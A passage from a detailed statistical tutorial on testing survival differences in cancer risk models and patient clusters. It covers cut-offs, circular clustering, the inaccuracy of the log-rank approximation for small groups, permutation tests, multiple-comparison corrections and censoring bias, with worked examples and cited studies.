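Naeemaee and colleagues report a similar case in 995 breast cancer patients. A median split on the activity of ERBB2, the gene for the HER2 protein, gave a p-value of 0.51, while 344 other cut-offs, none of them near the median, gave significant results. Neighbouring cut-offs produce nearly the same groups, so these 344 results are not independent evidence. They do make biological sense, because only about 15% of breast cancers have extra copies of the gene, and a median split groups those patients with many whose cancers don't. A fixed rule, such as always using the median, protects against false positives from searching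 for a cut-off, but it can easily hide a real effect.

Researchers can avoid both problems by testing the score without cutting it. A Cox model can use the score directly, with a flexible curve if the relationship may not be a straight line, and it gives one p-value. Faraggi and Simon also found that cut-off models can lose substantial power when risk changes continuously. The main exception is when risk changes abruptly at a true threshold, because a split there fits better than a smooth curve.

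Many researchers want a figure that shows doctors survival in months instead of hazard ratios. The ovarian cancer paper suggests using a Cox model to predict the restricted mean survival time for each score, then plotting it against the score. For the 193-gene score, the predicted average time lived in the first five years falls smoothly from about 47 months at the lowest scores to about 32 at the highest. Women at the 48th and 52nd percentiles therefore have almost the same prognosis on this plot. Researchers who also want Kaplan-Meier curves can draw them with a cut-off from the training patients and calculate the p-value from the continuous score.

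## What does a survival difference between clusters show?

Clusters have no underlying risk score that researchers could test instead, so they have to test the clusters themselves. It therefore matters whether survival times helped to form the clusters. A grouping is supervised if outcomes helped to form it and unsupervised otherwise.

Clusters can be supervised for the purposes of a log-rank test even when a paper's title calls the method unsupervised. In *Unsupervised risk factor identification across cancer types and data modalities*, Ferle and Ader (2025) train a neural network to make survival differ as much as possible between its clusters. They call this unsupervised because nobody tells the network which clusters are correct, but the network does learn from survival times.

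### Where survival enters the clustering

The k-means algorithm puts each patient in the cluster with the nearest centre, using only measurements such as gene activity. If those measurements are unrelated to survival, so are the clusters, and the ordinary log-rank test is valid without a separate test set. This holds only if the researchers fixed the number of clusters beforehand. *Topology-Aware Multi-Omics Tensor Graph Clustering for Cancer Subtype Identification* instead picks the number with the smallest p-value.

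However, such clusters often have similar survival. Bair and Tibshirani (2004), in *Semi-Supervised Methods to Predict Patient Survival from Gene Expression Data*, split patients with diffuse large B-cell lymphoma into two clusters by the activity of 7,399 genes, and a log-rank test comparing their survival gave p = 0.416. *Pan-cancer identification of clinically relevant genomic subtypes using outcome-weighted integrative clustering* shows how this can happen with a simulation of 300 patients in three risk groups, with median survival of 2, 3 and 4 years. Fifteen features follow the risk groups, another fifteen form three equally clear groups unrelated to survival, and 270 are noise. The k-means clusters matched the risk groups for only 67.5% of patients, and the clusters' survival curves did not separate.

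Bair and Tibshirani solved this by clustering on genes already linked to survival. They ranked the genes by their association with survival in 160 patients, then clustered 80 other patients on the top 25 genes. The p-value fell to 0.0001. The result is fair because the survival of those 80 patients influenced neither the choice of genes nor the clusters.

Selecting the genes and testing the clusters for a survival difference in the same patients would have made the test circular. Genes unrelated to survival that pass the selection by chance all correlate with the same survival times, so they also correlate slightly with one another. Clustering algorithms detect patterns that many features share, and the pattern these genes share is their correlation with survival.

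*CHST4 Gene as a Potential Predictor of Clinical Outcome*, a study of mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs), selected genes by Cox regression on survival and then clustered patients from the same dataset "without using outcome information". That description fits only the clustering step, since the gene selection used survival. The selection was strict, with an expected share of false positives below 1% among the selected genes, so it would rarely have picked any genes if none were related to survival. A survival difference between the clusters is therefore probably real. But the selection had already established the link with survival, so a log-rank test of the clusters adds no independent evidence, and the gap between the curves will tend to be too wide.

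Other methods use survival in the clustering itself. The survClust software, from the pan-cancer paper, fits a Cox model to each feature and weights the feature by the size of its log hazard ratio. A feature with a hazard ratio of 1 gets no weight, so it cannot affect which patients count as similar. In the simulation, the weighting raised the share of correctly grouped patients from 67.5% to 97%.

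To keep the test fair, survClust uses the cross-validated labels described earlier and calculates the feature weights from the training folds alone. It matches clusters from different folds by their centres, because matching them by the survival of the left-out patients would make the test circular again. After the 50 rounds, it assigns each patient to the cluster they were placed in most often.

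A patient's own survival influenced none of that patient's 50 labels, so the voting avoids the mistake in the studies that averaged cut-offs over folds. Patients still influence one another's labels, so an exact p-value would require shuffling the outcomes and rerunning the whole pipeline, as in the kidney cancer study. *Unsupervised dense random survival forests identify interpretable patient profiles* (2026) addresses a similar problem with subgroups built and selected from the data by replacing the usual chi-squared threshold with an empirically calibrated one.

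### Testing the measurements that formed the clusters

Researchers often then test which measurements differ between their clusters. This is circular even if nobody looked at survival, because the algorithm grouped the patients so that those measurements would differ.

In *Post-clustering difference testing*, Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022) drew 200 random values from a single normal distribution, had an algorithm form two clusters, and compared the cluster means with a t-test. They repeated this 2,000 times, and the p-values were far too small. In a rough calculation, splitting a normal distribution in the middle gives two halves whose means are 1.6 standard deviations apart. With 100 values in each half, the t-statistic is about 19 and the p-value is below 10⁻⁴⁰, even though all the values come from one population.

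Ferle and Ader's network sorted patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, into three clusters using ten blood measurements. All ten differed between the clusters with p < 0.001, which Ferle and Ader describe as "confirming the biological relevance" of the clusters. But a network that sorts patients by their blood measurements will produce clusters with different blood measurements, so these differences confirm very little. They tested only held-out patients, but this does not solve the problem, because the network places new patients using the same ten measurements. The survival difference between the clusters is much better evidence of their biological relevance.

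Some tests of the measurements are valid. Hivert and colleagues calculate how large the difference would typically be among datasets in which the algorithm finds the same clusters. Wang, Lin and Zhao (2024), in *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering*, cluster each half of the data separately and keep the features that distinguish the clusters strongly and in the same direction in both halves.

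### Why small clusters break the chi-squared approximation

Even when the clustering did not use survival data, the log-rank p-value can be badly wrong if a cluster is small. The test's chi-squared approximation works well only when every group has many events and the groups are of similar size, which a clustering algorithm does not guarantee.

Consider an extreme case. One of 100 patients forms a cluster alone and is the first to die. At that moment the cluster has 1 of the 100 patients at risk, so E = 0.01 and V = 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Nobody in the cluster is at risk afterwards, so later deaths add nothing. The statistic is

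$$\chi^2 = \frac{(1-0.01)^2}{0.0099} = 99$$

and the chi-squared p-value is about 2.5 × 10⁻²³. But any of the 100 patients was equally likely to be the first to die, so the true probability of this result is 1 in 100. If all 100 patients eventually die, a randomly chosen one-patient cluster is "significant" at 0.05 whenever its patient is among the first 16 to die or is the very last. That happens 17% of the time.

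The trouble comes from V, which grows only while the cluster has patients at risk. If the members of a small cluster die early, V stays tiny and the statistic becomes very large. V keeps growing if they live long, which keeps the statistic modest, so the approximation can also hide a real difference. *Accurate Computation of Survival Statistics in Genome-Wide Studies* (Vandin, Papoutsaki and colleagues, 2015) reports errors in both directions in published cancer studies. One study compared 2 patients with 14 others and reported p = 0.012, but the exact value was 0.17. Another found that 14 patients with a particular brain tumour mutation lived longer than 115 without it, and reported p = 0.002 when the exact value was 0.0005.

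### How to run an exact or permutation test

An exact test calculates the p-value by going through the possible groupings of the patients instead of using the chi-squared distribution. There are 252 ways to choose five "high risk" patients from the ten invented patients in the first section, few enough to check them all. In 16 of these, O − E is at least as far from zero as the observed 2.19, so the exact p-value is 16/252, or 0.063. The two chi-squared formulas gave 0.04 and 0.052.

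With hundreds of patients there are too many combinations to list, so researchers sample them. They shuffle the cluster labels among the patients, keeping the cluster sizes the same, and recalculate the log-rank statistic. After perhaps 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share of statistics at least as large as the original. If the clustering didn't use survival data, researchers don't need to rerun it after each shuffle, so the test takes seconds or minutes.

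Vandin and colleagues calculate that estimating a p-value as small as 10⁻⁹ takes at least 10¹¹ shuffles, which would run for more than eight days with 200 patients. Their program, ExaLT, instead goes through the patients in order of survival time. At each step it updates the probability of every possible running total of O − E, merging nearly equal totals to keep the list short. It can estimate a p-value of about 10⁻¹³ for 200 patients in under two hours.

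Plain shuffling assumes that censoring is the same in every cluster. Vandin and colleagues consider this reasonable for gene mutations, which should not affect how long a study follows a patient. The assumption is less safe for clusters. For example, if samples from one hospital cluster together because of how its laboratory handled them, and that hospital joined the study late, its cluster will have shorter follow-up. Other versions of the test allow censoring to differ between clusters. One keeps the original risk sets and, at each event time, randomly selects which of the patients at risk had the event.

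### How large the errors are in real data

In *Inaccuracy of the log‐rank approximation in cancer data analysis*, Rappoport and Shamir (2019) compared chi-squared p-values from the log-rank test with p-values from a permutation test that allows follow-up to differ between clusters. They did this for 90 clusterings, produced by nine methods on ten cohorts from The Cancer Genome Atlas.

Under the chi-squared test, 37 of the 90 clusterings were significant. In 30 of these 37, the p-value was too small, falling below the 95% confidence interval from the permutation test. In 17 it was too small by a factor of two or more, and three of the 37 were not significant under the permutation test. In the worst case, a clustering of kidney cancers, the p-value was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ under the chi-squared test and 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ under the permutation test. When Rappoport and Shamir shuffled the labels of that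 clustering a million times, 10.9% of the shuffles had a chi-squared p-value of 0.05 or less.

A large cohort does not prevent this. Rappoport and Shamir took 621 breast cancer patients, put 30 of them at random into three clusters of ten, and left the rest in a fourth. More than 8% of these random clusterings were significant, and the rate rose as they added more small clusters. They also tested a breast cancer clustering that Gabasova and colleagues had published in 2017 with p = 0.038. They did not have the original labels, but when they shuffled the labels of a clustering of the same data, 13.5% of the shuffles gave a p-value of 0.038 or less.

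The problem usually doesn't change the result of a single test at the 0.05 level, since 34 of the 37 significant clusterings stayed significant. It is much worse when researchers run thousands of tests and look only at the smallest p-values. Vandin and colleagues randomised a dataset of mutations in 6,184 genes so that no mutation had any connection with survival. For each gene, they compared the small group of patients with a mutation to the large group without one. They then applied the Bonferroni correction, which here requires a p-value below 0.05/6,184, or about 0.000008. With a valid test, the chance of getting any false discoveries would be at most 5%. The standard log-rank test in the statistics program R produced 110 false discoveries, and the exact test produced none.

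The approximation can also change which results look most important. In real data on glioblastoma, none of R's top 26 genes were among the exact test's top 26. Vandin and colleagues found that imbalance between the groups affected the approximation's accuracy more than the number of patients did, and that the approximation could still be poor with 100 patients in the smaller group.

### Training a model on the log-rank statistic

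Some recent methods use the log-rank statistic to form the clusters as well as to test them. *K-Survival Means* (Alabdallah, 2026) assigns each patient to the nearest centre, as in k-means, but moves the centres to increase the survival differences between clusters. The score it maximises is the number of cluster pairs with a significant log-rank test, multiplied by the sum of their log-rank statistics.

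Training a neural network requires a score that changes smoothly as the network's weights change, but the ordinary log-rank statistic jumps whenever a patient switches groups. Ferle and Ader avoid these jumps by counting fractions of patients. If the network gives a patient a 70% probability of belonging to group A, that patient counts as 0.7 of a person in group A's risk set and, if they die, as 0.7 of a death. The formulas for O, E and V otherwise stay the same.

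Ferle and Ader's first attempts produced very lopsided groups, possibly because the log-rank statistic can be high even when one group is tiny. In the example with 100 patients, putting only the first patient to die in one group gives a statistic of 99, while a perfect split between the first 50 to die and the other 50 gives only 121. Ferle and Ader therefore added a penalty that is zero when all the groups are equal in size and grows as they become unequal. Like the balanced hazard ratio, it discourages small groups even when they are useful.

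P-values calculated on the training patients are meaningless for such a model, so Ferle and Ader correctly report results only for held-out patients, using five-fold cross-validation. For 998 myeloma patients in three groups, the p-value was 2.4 × 10⁻²⁵ and the C-index was 0.644. Another network used CT scans to sort 422 lung cancer patients into two groups, with median survival of 446 days in one and 806 days in the other (p = 2.4 × 10⁻⁷). Pooling the folds makes these p-values somewhat too small, but no plausible correction would raise either to near 0.05.

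These held-out results show that the blood tests and scans contain information about survival, and that the networks learned some of it. They do not show that the networks sort patients especially well. About 370 of the lung cancer patients died, so the p-value implies a hazard ratio of roughly 1.7 if the groups are similar in size. In pairs with one patient from each group, the higher-risk patient would then die first about 63% of the time. The results also provide little evidence about the right number of groups, which Ferle and Ader fixed in advance. They chose three for myeloma because existing staging systems have three stages. They acknowledge that any new risk factor found this way would need testing in independent cohorts.

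### The log-rank statistic as a benchmark score

Nobody knows the true subtypes of most cancers, so developers of clustering methods often rank the methods by how well their clusters separate patients by survival. *MLOmics* (2024), a cancer database for machine learning, includes the log-rank p-value among its standard scores. *Decoupled contrastive multi-view clustering with adaptive false negative elimination for cancer subtyping* uses it to compare a new method with 19 others on ten datasets. A p-value of 0.001 scores 3, and smaller p-values score higher.

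On that scale, the kidney cancer clustering that Rappoport and Shamir examined would score above 15.7 with the chi-squared p-value but 4.2 with the permutation test. A method can therefore rank higher by producing a tiny cluster of patients who died early. Permutation p-values would remove this advantage, and they take very little computation for a single clustering.

The way each method divides patients can also decide which method ranks higher. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Clustering Survival Machines with Interpretable Expert Distributions*, compared their method with Cox models and others by the log-rank statistic in held-out data. Their method could form groups of any size, but they split the Cox model's predictions into equal-sized groups. On a liver disease dataset, the statistic in one run was 358 for their method and 176 for the Cox model. Yet the Cox model had a slightly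 higher average C-index there (0.848 against 0.836). If the two models order patients about equally well, most of the gap in the log-rank statistic probably comes from where each method divides them.

Alabdallah scores methods by the share of cluster pairs whose survival differs significantly in a held-out test set. His basic method reached 100% on all four datasets, but so did ordinary k-means, which does not use survival data. His method also found no more clusters than k-means.

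| Method | FLCHAIN | SUPPORT | METABRIC | NWTCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary k-means | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| K-Survival Means | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| K-Survival Means on compressed data | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The table gives the number of clusters, and every pair of clusters differed significantly in all twelve cases. The new method did better only after principal component analysis had reduced each patient's measurements to five numbers. With two clusters there is only one pair, so a score of 100% means that a single test was significant, which is easy to achieve in a large dataset. SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill hospital patients, has about 9,100 patients and 6,200 deaths. If a fifth of the patients were in the test set, a hazard ratio of 1.17 between two clusters of equal size would usually be significant.

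### When one cluster produces the whole result

Rappoport and Shamir point out that with three or more groups, one group whose survival differs from the rest is enough to make the log-rank test significant. A small p-value for five clusters could mean five levels of risk, or one cluster with poor survival and four with similar survival.

*CMGL* (2026) divides 314 kidney cancer patients into clusters of 28, 206 and 80. It chose the number of clusters partly by the log-rank p-value. The overall p-value for death from the cancer is 3.7 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a log-rank statistic of about 34.3 with three groups. Comparing only the clusters of 206 and 80 gives a p-value of 4.2 × 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to a statistic of about 34.5. These two clusters differ greatly, with five-year survival of 84% and 47%, and they account for essentially the whole overall result. The overall p-value is therefore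 no evidence that the other 28 patients form a separate risk group.

Pairwise comparisons show which clusters differ in survival. If one of five clusters has different survival and the other four are alike, only 4 of the 10 pairs truly differ. Small clusters have few events, so their survival can differ without a significant p-value.

### Risk groups and types of disease

Survival can differ between clusters even when there is only one type of patient, although researchers often describe such clusters as subtypes of a disease. In the earlier example, risk rises smoothly with a score that has a hazard ratio of 1.35 per standard deviation. If a researcher runs k-means with two clusters, it will divide the patients near the average score, much like a median split. With 150 events, the log-rank test will usually be significant. The test is valid and the difference in survival is real, but the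 boundary between the clusters is arbitrary. Four clusters would give four curves in order of risk, and with enough patients those would differ significantly too.

Conversely, distinct types can end up in one cluster because they have the same survival. Ferle and Ader tested their method on images of handwritten digits with simulated survival times. The digits 1 to 3 shared one survival distribution, 4 to 6 another, and 7 to 9 a third. The network recovered the three groups with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.98. This grouping by risk was successful, but it would be a wrong guide to what the images show because it puts ones, twos and threes together.

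Evidence for distinct types has to come mainly from the measurements. One sign is that few patients fall between the clusters, and one of Hivert and colleagues' tests checks for this by testing whether a measurement's distribution has more than one peak. Another sign is that researchers find the same clusters when they cluster a second cohort from scratch. Clusters that fail these checks may still be useful for prognosis, just as cancer stages are useful even though tumours grow continuously.

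## How many comparisons lie behind a reported p-value?

A published survival figure is usually one of many that researchers could have drawn from the same data. They can count deaths or recurrences, include all patients or only one subtype, and form two, three or four groups. They can also train several models, each from several random seeds (numbers that set the random starting point of training). Each choice multiplies the number of possible figures. *Benchmarking Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Survival Prediction* (Gustafsson, Boissin and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models that turn microscope images of tumours into measurements for predicting survival. It used two outcomes, each in all patients and in the most common subtype, and formed two, three or four risk groups. That allows 13 × 4 × 3 = 156 log-rank tests, without counting the choice of cut-off.

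Gustafsson and colleagues report C-indices for all 13 models, so readers can see most of these comparisons. They also trained with five seeds and averaged the risk scores, so they did not have to choose a seed. Other comparisons are easier to miss. *Anchor-driven Multi-modal Multi-scale Expert Selection for Survival Prediction* reports 20 alternatives to its final model, with different inputs, components and settings, and the final model has the highest average C-index. At least one setting came from these comparisons, which used cross-validation on three of the five cohorts in the survival figure. The choice of model therefore depended partly on these patients' outcomes, even though each patient's score came from a version trained without that patient.

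If survival never truly differs between the groups and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of k tests falls below a threshold α is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^k$$

as *Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests* (2020) explains for comparisons of algorithms. With α = 0.05, the chance is 23% for five tests, 64% for twenty and over 99.9% for 156.

Tests on the same patients are usually not independent, unlike tests on separate cohorts. Suppose ten useless models each split the same patients at the median, and any two of them give 90% of patients the same label. The correlation between any two test statistics is then about 0.8, and the chance of at least one false positive is about 17%, compared with 40% for ten independent tests. The average is still one false positive in every twenty tests, but the false positives cluster, so most datasets have none and a few have several. Agreement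 among similar models is therefore weak evidence, because when one is significant by chance, the others often are too.

### Overall, pairwise and trend tests

With K groups there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four groups have six pairs and six groups have fifteen. The overall log-rank test compares all the groups in a single test, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but it does not show which groups differ. *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026) sets out how the test combines the groups' values of O − E and allows for the correlation between them, which arises because the groups share a risk set at each event time.

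*Pairwise Multiple Comparison Adjustment Procedure for Survival Functions with Right-Censored Data* (Colak, Ozen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with 815 patients waiting for a liver transplant. The event was receiving a transplant, and the groups were the four blood types. The overall statistic was 45.5 with three degrees of freedom (p < 0.001). Pairwise tests showed that waiting times differed between every pair of blood types except B and AB.

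They also simulated four groups with identical survival. At least one of the six uncorrected log-rank tests was significant in 19% to 22% of datasets. The rate would be 26% if the tests were independent, but tests that share a group are correlated. GraphPad, which makes the statistics program Prism, advises against uncorrected pairwise tests unless users have very good reasons.

Many researchers run uncorrected pairwise tests only if the overall test is significant. This is valid for three groups but not for four. Closed testing, which *Making all pairwise comparisons in multi-arm clinical trials without control treatment* (2024) describes, explains why. It lets researchers call a pair different only if they can also reject, at the 0.05 level, every combination of null hypotheses that includes that pair. With three groups, the only such combination is that all three are the same, which the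 overall test covers. With four groups there are other combinations, which the overall test does not cover. If one group has very poor survival and the other three are identical, the overall test will nearly always be significant, and the chance of finding a false difference among the other three is about 12%.

The trend test for ordered groups gives each group a number, such as 1 to 4, and tests whether O − E rises with that number. It has one degree of freedom, however many groups there are. The order must come from the risk score, not from the survival curves. If researchers ordered four groups with identical true survival by their observed survival, a trend test would be significant nearly a quarter of the time.

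### Correcting a set of p-values

Suppose a model sorts patients into four equal groups, from A (lowest risk) to D (highest), and the six pairwise tests give the invented p-values below. The other columns show the thresholds for three common corrections.

| Pair | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.0027 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| B and D | 0.0093 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
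| C and D | 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| A and C | 0.48 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| B and C | 0.76 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here six, and only A and D differ by this standard. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It finds two differences. Both methods keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are related. Holm's method never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

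The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. The method finds the last row whose p-value is below that row's threshold. The differences in that row and every row above it count as significant, which gives three here. This weaker guarantee is better suited to a search through thousands of genes, where a few false leads are tolerable, than to a claim about four risk groups.

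For these p-values, the overall test would give about 0.012 and the trend test about 0.003. The trend is significant only because of group D, so neither test shows that there are four levels of risk.

Corrections can also use the correlation between tests. Dormuth, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bonferroni*, describe Bonferroni-adjusted log-rank tests as standard in clinical settings, but sometimes inefficient. Their alternatives compare the largest test statistic with the values it would take by chance, given how the tests are correlated. The gain can be small for ordinary pairwise log-rank tests. In one of Colak and colleagues' simulations, a correction of this kind raised power from 79% to 80%. Making fewer comparisons helps more. With four groups, comparing three of them with the fourth as a reference takes three tests, while comparing every pair takes six, so the Bonferroni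 threshold doubles.

Researchers also have to decide which tests to count together. *HistoAtlas* (2026), which relates 38 features of tumour images to survival in many cancers, applies the Benjamini-Hochberg method separately for each combination of cancer, outcome and set of adjustment variables. It names overall survival as the main outcome and records the number of tests behind each corrected p-value. This system is reasonable and unusually clear, but its correction does not cover a reader's search for the most striking result across all the cancers, which involves far more than 38 tests.

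### Testing the smallest p-value

Bonferroni and Holm apply the same penalty to ten nearly identical models as to ten unrelated ones. A permutation test of the smallest p-value accounts for the similarity between models. As in earlier permutation tests, researchers shuffle the outcomes many times and retrain any model trained on outcomes. After each shuffle, they run every candidate test and record the smallest p-value. They then compare the smallest p-value in the real data with these recorded values. Similar models tend to give similar p-values in the shuffled data too, so adding another one changes the correction little.

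*Dense random survival forests identify interpretable patient profiles with heterogeneous treatment benefit* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to search for differences in treatment effect. The data came from 822 patients with colorectal cancer in a randomised trial that added the drug panitumumab to chemotherapy. The method tries several numbers of clusters and describes each clustering with a small decision tree. It then tests whether the drug's effect differs between the tree's groups, and keeps the clustering with the smallest p-value.

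To allow for this search, Li and colleagues shuffled the treatment labels 1,000 times, which lowered the threshold for the smallest p-value from 0.05 to 0.006, about what a Bonferroni correction for eight tests would give. Because this threshold is estimated from 1,000 shuffles, its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 3.6% to 6.4%. A more serious problem, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that shuffling treatment labels removes any effect of the drug, whereas the null hypothesis is only that the effect is the same for everyone.

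Their method found that the drug helped patients whose tumours had no KRAS mutation, the same group for whom regulators had approved it. The match is reassuring, although the method had only three patient characteristics in the dataset to choose from.

### Merging groups until they differ

The software in *PISA* also uses repeated tests to form groups, merging them until every pair differs significantly. When it works from a Cox model, it starts with six groups, which form fifteen pairs. Pairwise p-values for the final groups add no evidence if they are computed on the patients used to form those groups, because the merging guarantees that they are significant.

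A useless score can still appear to predict survival after groups are merged, because merging tends to combine the groups that happened to live longest and, separately, those that happened to die soonest. This exaggerates the remaining difference. By a rough calculation, six groups with identical true survival would end up as two or more "significantly different" groups more than a third of the time.

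A fair test of such groups is to compare their survival in patients who weren't used to form them, as *PISA* does. Its four breast cancer groups, formed with Dutch patients, stayed well separated in 696 German patients. The results were weaker for patients whose cancer had spread to the spine. In one version with six groups, the curve of the group with the worst prognosis overlapped with the others in 339 external patients. Few of these patients were in that group, so the overlap could be due to chance.

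### Why p-values cannot rank models

Researchers often treat the model with the smallest log-rank p-value as the one that separates patients best. *MergeSurv* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to combine survival models for different cancers into one. Tran and colleagues divided the patients in each of four cohorts into thirds by out-of-fold risk score, and they state that they did not correct the log-rank p-values for multiple comparisons. One of the two versions of MergeSurv had the lowest p-value in three of the four cohorts. Tran and colleagues interpret these p-values, which were between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 7 × 10⁻⁶, as a sign of "stronger statistical separation".

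The lack of correction hardly affects the conclusion that the groups differ, because the largest of these p-values would stay below 0.001 even if multiplied by 100. But these p-values, corrected or not, don't show that MergeSurv is better than its competitors. MergeSurv had two versions, so it had two chances to come first in each cohort. If both versions and five competitors were equally good, one of the two would come first in at least three cohorts about 7% of the time. The average C-index was 0.677 for the better version and 0.663 for the best competing method for sequential training, a small gap given how much the results varied. A competitor came first on a different C-index, which adjusts for censoring.

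Comparing p-values is even less informative when the numbers of events differ. Gustafsson and colleagues found the strongest separation for recurrence or death in all patients and the weakest for recurrence alone in the common subtype, "as reflected by progressively larger log-rank p-values". The p-values rise as the number of events falls. The table gives the C-index of H-optimus-1, the best model overall, and its last column shows the p-value that the formula for z in the second section would give for two groups of equal size with a hazard ratio of 2.

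| Outcome and patients | Events | C-index | p-value for a hazard ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence or death, all patients | 615 | 0.678 | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Recurrence or death, subtype | 475 | 0.670 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Recurrence only, all patients | 233 | 0.702 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Recurrence only, subtype | 157 | 0.670 | 10⁻⁵ |

The p-values would therefore rank in this order even if the hazard ratio were the same in every row and the groups were equally well separated. The model had its highest C-index when predicting recurrence alone in all patients, but the differences between rows are small enough to be due to chance.

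Comparing two models' p-values can mislead, even when both models are tested on the same patients and so have the same number of events. Suppose one model gives z = 2.6 (p = 0.01) and the other gives z = 1.3 (p = 0.19). If the two median splits give 80% of patients the same label, the correlation between the z-values is about 0.6. The difference of 1.3 then has a standard error of √(2 − 2 × 0.6), or 0.89, which gives p = 0.15, so there is no good evidence that the first grouping is better. Only the 20% of patients with different labels provide information about which grouping is better, and they may include very few events.

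### Comparing two models directly

A direct comparison estimates the difference between the models and its uncertainty, usually with a paired bootstrap. Researchers draw a random sample of patients, with replacement, from the test set, calculate both models' C-indices in that sample, and subtract one from the other. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms a 95% confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, that is evidence that one model has the higher C-index. The same procedure works for other measures, such as the gap in five-year survival between high-risk and low-risk patients.

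Gustafsson and colleagues used 10,000 bootstrap samples to calculate a separate interval for each model. They rightly describe the differences between models as modest, citing the overlap between intervals, but that overlap does not show that the differences could be due to chance. For recurrence or death in all patients, H-optimus-1 had a C-index of 0.678 (interval 0.656 to 0.700) and an older model, UNI, had 0.657 (0.635 to 0.680). If the two C-indices varied independently from sample to sample, the p-value for the difference would be about 0.19. But an unusually easy sample of patients tends to raise both, and if their correlation were 0.8, the p-value would be below 0.01. The published intervals are compatible with either p-value, and a paired bootstrap on the same risk scores would show which is closer.

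Thirteen models form 78 pairs, so comparing all of them would again require a correction. Choosing one reference model beforehand would reduce the comparisons to twelve.

### Plans made in advance

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before the analysis. For a risk model, the plan can name the main outcome, the patients, the exact version of the model, the number of groups, the cut-off and the test. The p-value from that one analysis needs no correction, because the researchers had no alternatives to choose from after seeing the results. They can still run other analyses and label them exploratory. A plan is less convincing for a public dataset such as The Cancer Genome Atlas, since the researchers may already know a lot about its outcomes.

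Neither a plan nor a correction makes a p-value valid when the groups are tested on the patients who trained the model. Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg all assume that each p-value is valid on its own, and re-substitution breaks that assumption from the first test. In the earlier example with 50 useless features, a Bonferroni correction for 156 tests would raise the p-value only from about 10⁻⁸ to about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

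## How can censoring and the starting time distort the curves?

Even a single planned test on patients not used to develop the model can be misleading. The Kaplan-Meier curve and the log-rank test both assume that patients who leave a study have the same prospects as similar patients who stay. They also assume that each patient's group was known when follow-up started. Data from hospital records, which many risk models use, often violate one or both assumptions.

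### Three kinds of censoring

*Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three assumptions about censoring. Under random censoring, the time at which a patient leaves is unrelated to when the event would happen, as when a study closes on a fixed date. Under independent censoring, the two times may be related, but only through recorded features. Under dependent censoring, they remain related even among patients with the same recorded features, for example because people stop coming to the clinic when they become too ill to travel.

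Censoring that is independent of survival among patients with the same tumour grade can still distort the curve for a whole group, but researchers can correct for it. Suppose a group has 50 patients with high-grade tumours and 50 with low-grade tumours. If 40% of the high-grade patients and 80% of the low-grade patients survive the first year, one-year survival is 60%. If half the high-grade patients move away at the start, the curve shows 50 survivors among the 75 who remain, or 67%. Counting each remaining high-grade patient twice restores the 60%. This method, called inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting, gives each patient a weight of one divided by the estimated chance that such a patient is still under observation.

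Such a correction is not possible for dependent censoring without further assumptions. Suppose a model labels 100 patients high-risk. Twenty are lost to follow-up at the start, and all 20 die within the year. Of the other 80, 20 also die. True one-year survival is 60%, but the curve shows 75% because it is based only on the 80 patients under observation, 60 of whom survived.

If only 5 of the 20 missing patients had died, the study's records would look the same and 75% would be correct. For each patient, researchers see only the event or the censoring, whichever comes first. Tsiatis proved in 1975 that such data cannot determine the survival probabilities unless one assumes that the times of the event and the censoring are independent, and warned that results based on that assumption "may have no resemblance to reality". The notes *Heckman and Honoré (1989)* restate the theorem to say that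 some model with independent times fits the observed data equally well, however the times are really related. Enrolling more patients would therefore not remove the need for the assumption.

Researchers have to judge the assumption from what they know about why patients left. Zabor, Pennell and Patil (2026), in *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies*, consider it generally harmless when patients leave because the study closes. They find loss of contact more worrying, since patients may have become too ill to attend or gone elsewhere after a recurrence. The bias can also go the other way. *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* points out that some people drop out because they have recovered and no longer need the study's support.

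### Loss in one group only

If the same kind of loss affects both groups equally, both curves are wrong, but a difference between them is still evidence of a real difference. Loss in only one group is much more dangerous because it can make the curves differ when the groups don't.

Suppose a useless model forms two groups of 100, each with a true one-year survival of 60%. The high-risk group has complete follow-up. In the low-risk group, 20 patients are lost to follow-up at the start and die within the year, as in the example above. The curves then show one-year survival of 60% in the high-risk group and 75% in the low-risk group. If doctors record the deaths at a single visit after one year, the log-rank statistic is 4.5 and the p-value is 0.03.

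The same loss can hide a real difference. If true survival is 60% in the high-risk group and 75% in the low-risk group, complete follow-up would give a p-value of 0.02. But if the 20 patients are lost to follow-up from the high-risk group, both curves show 75% survival and the log-rank statistic is zero.

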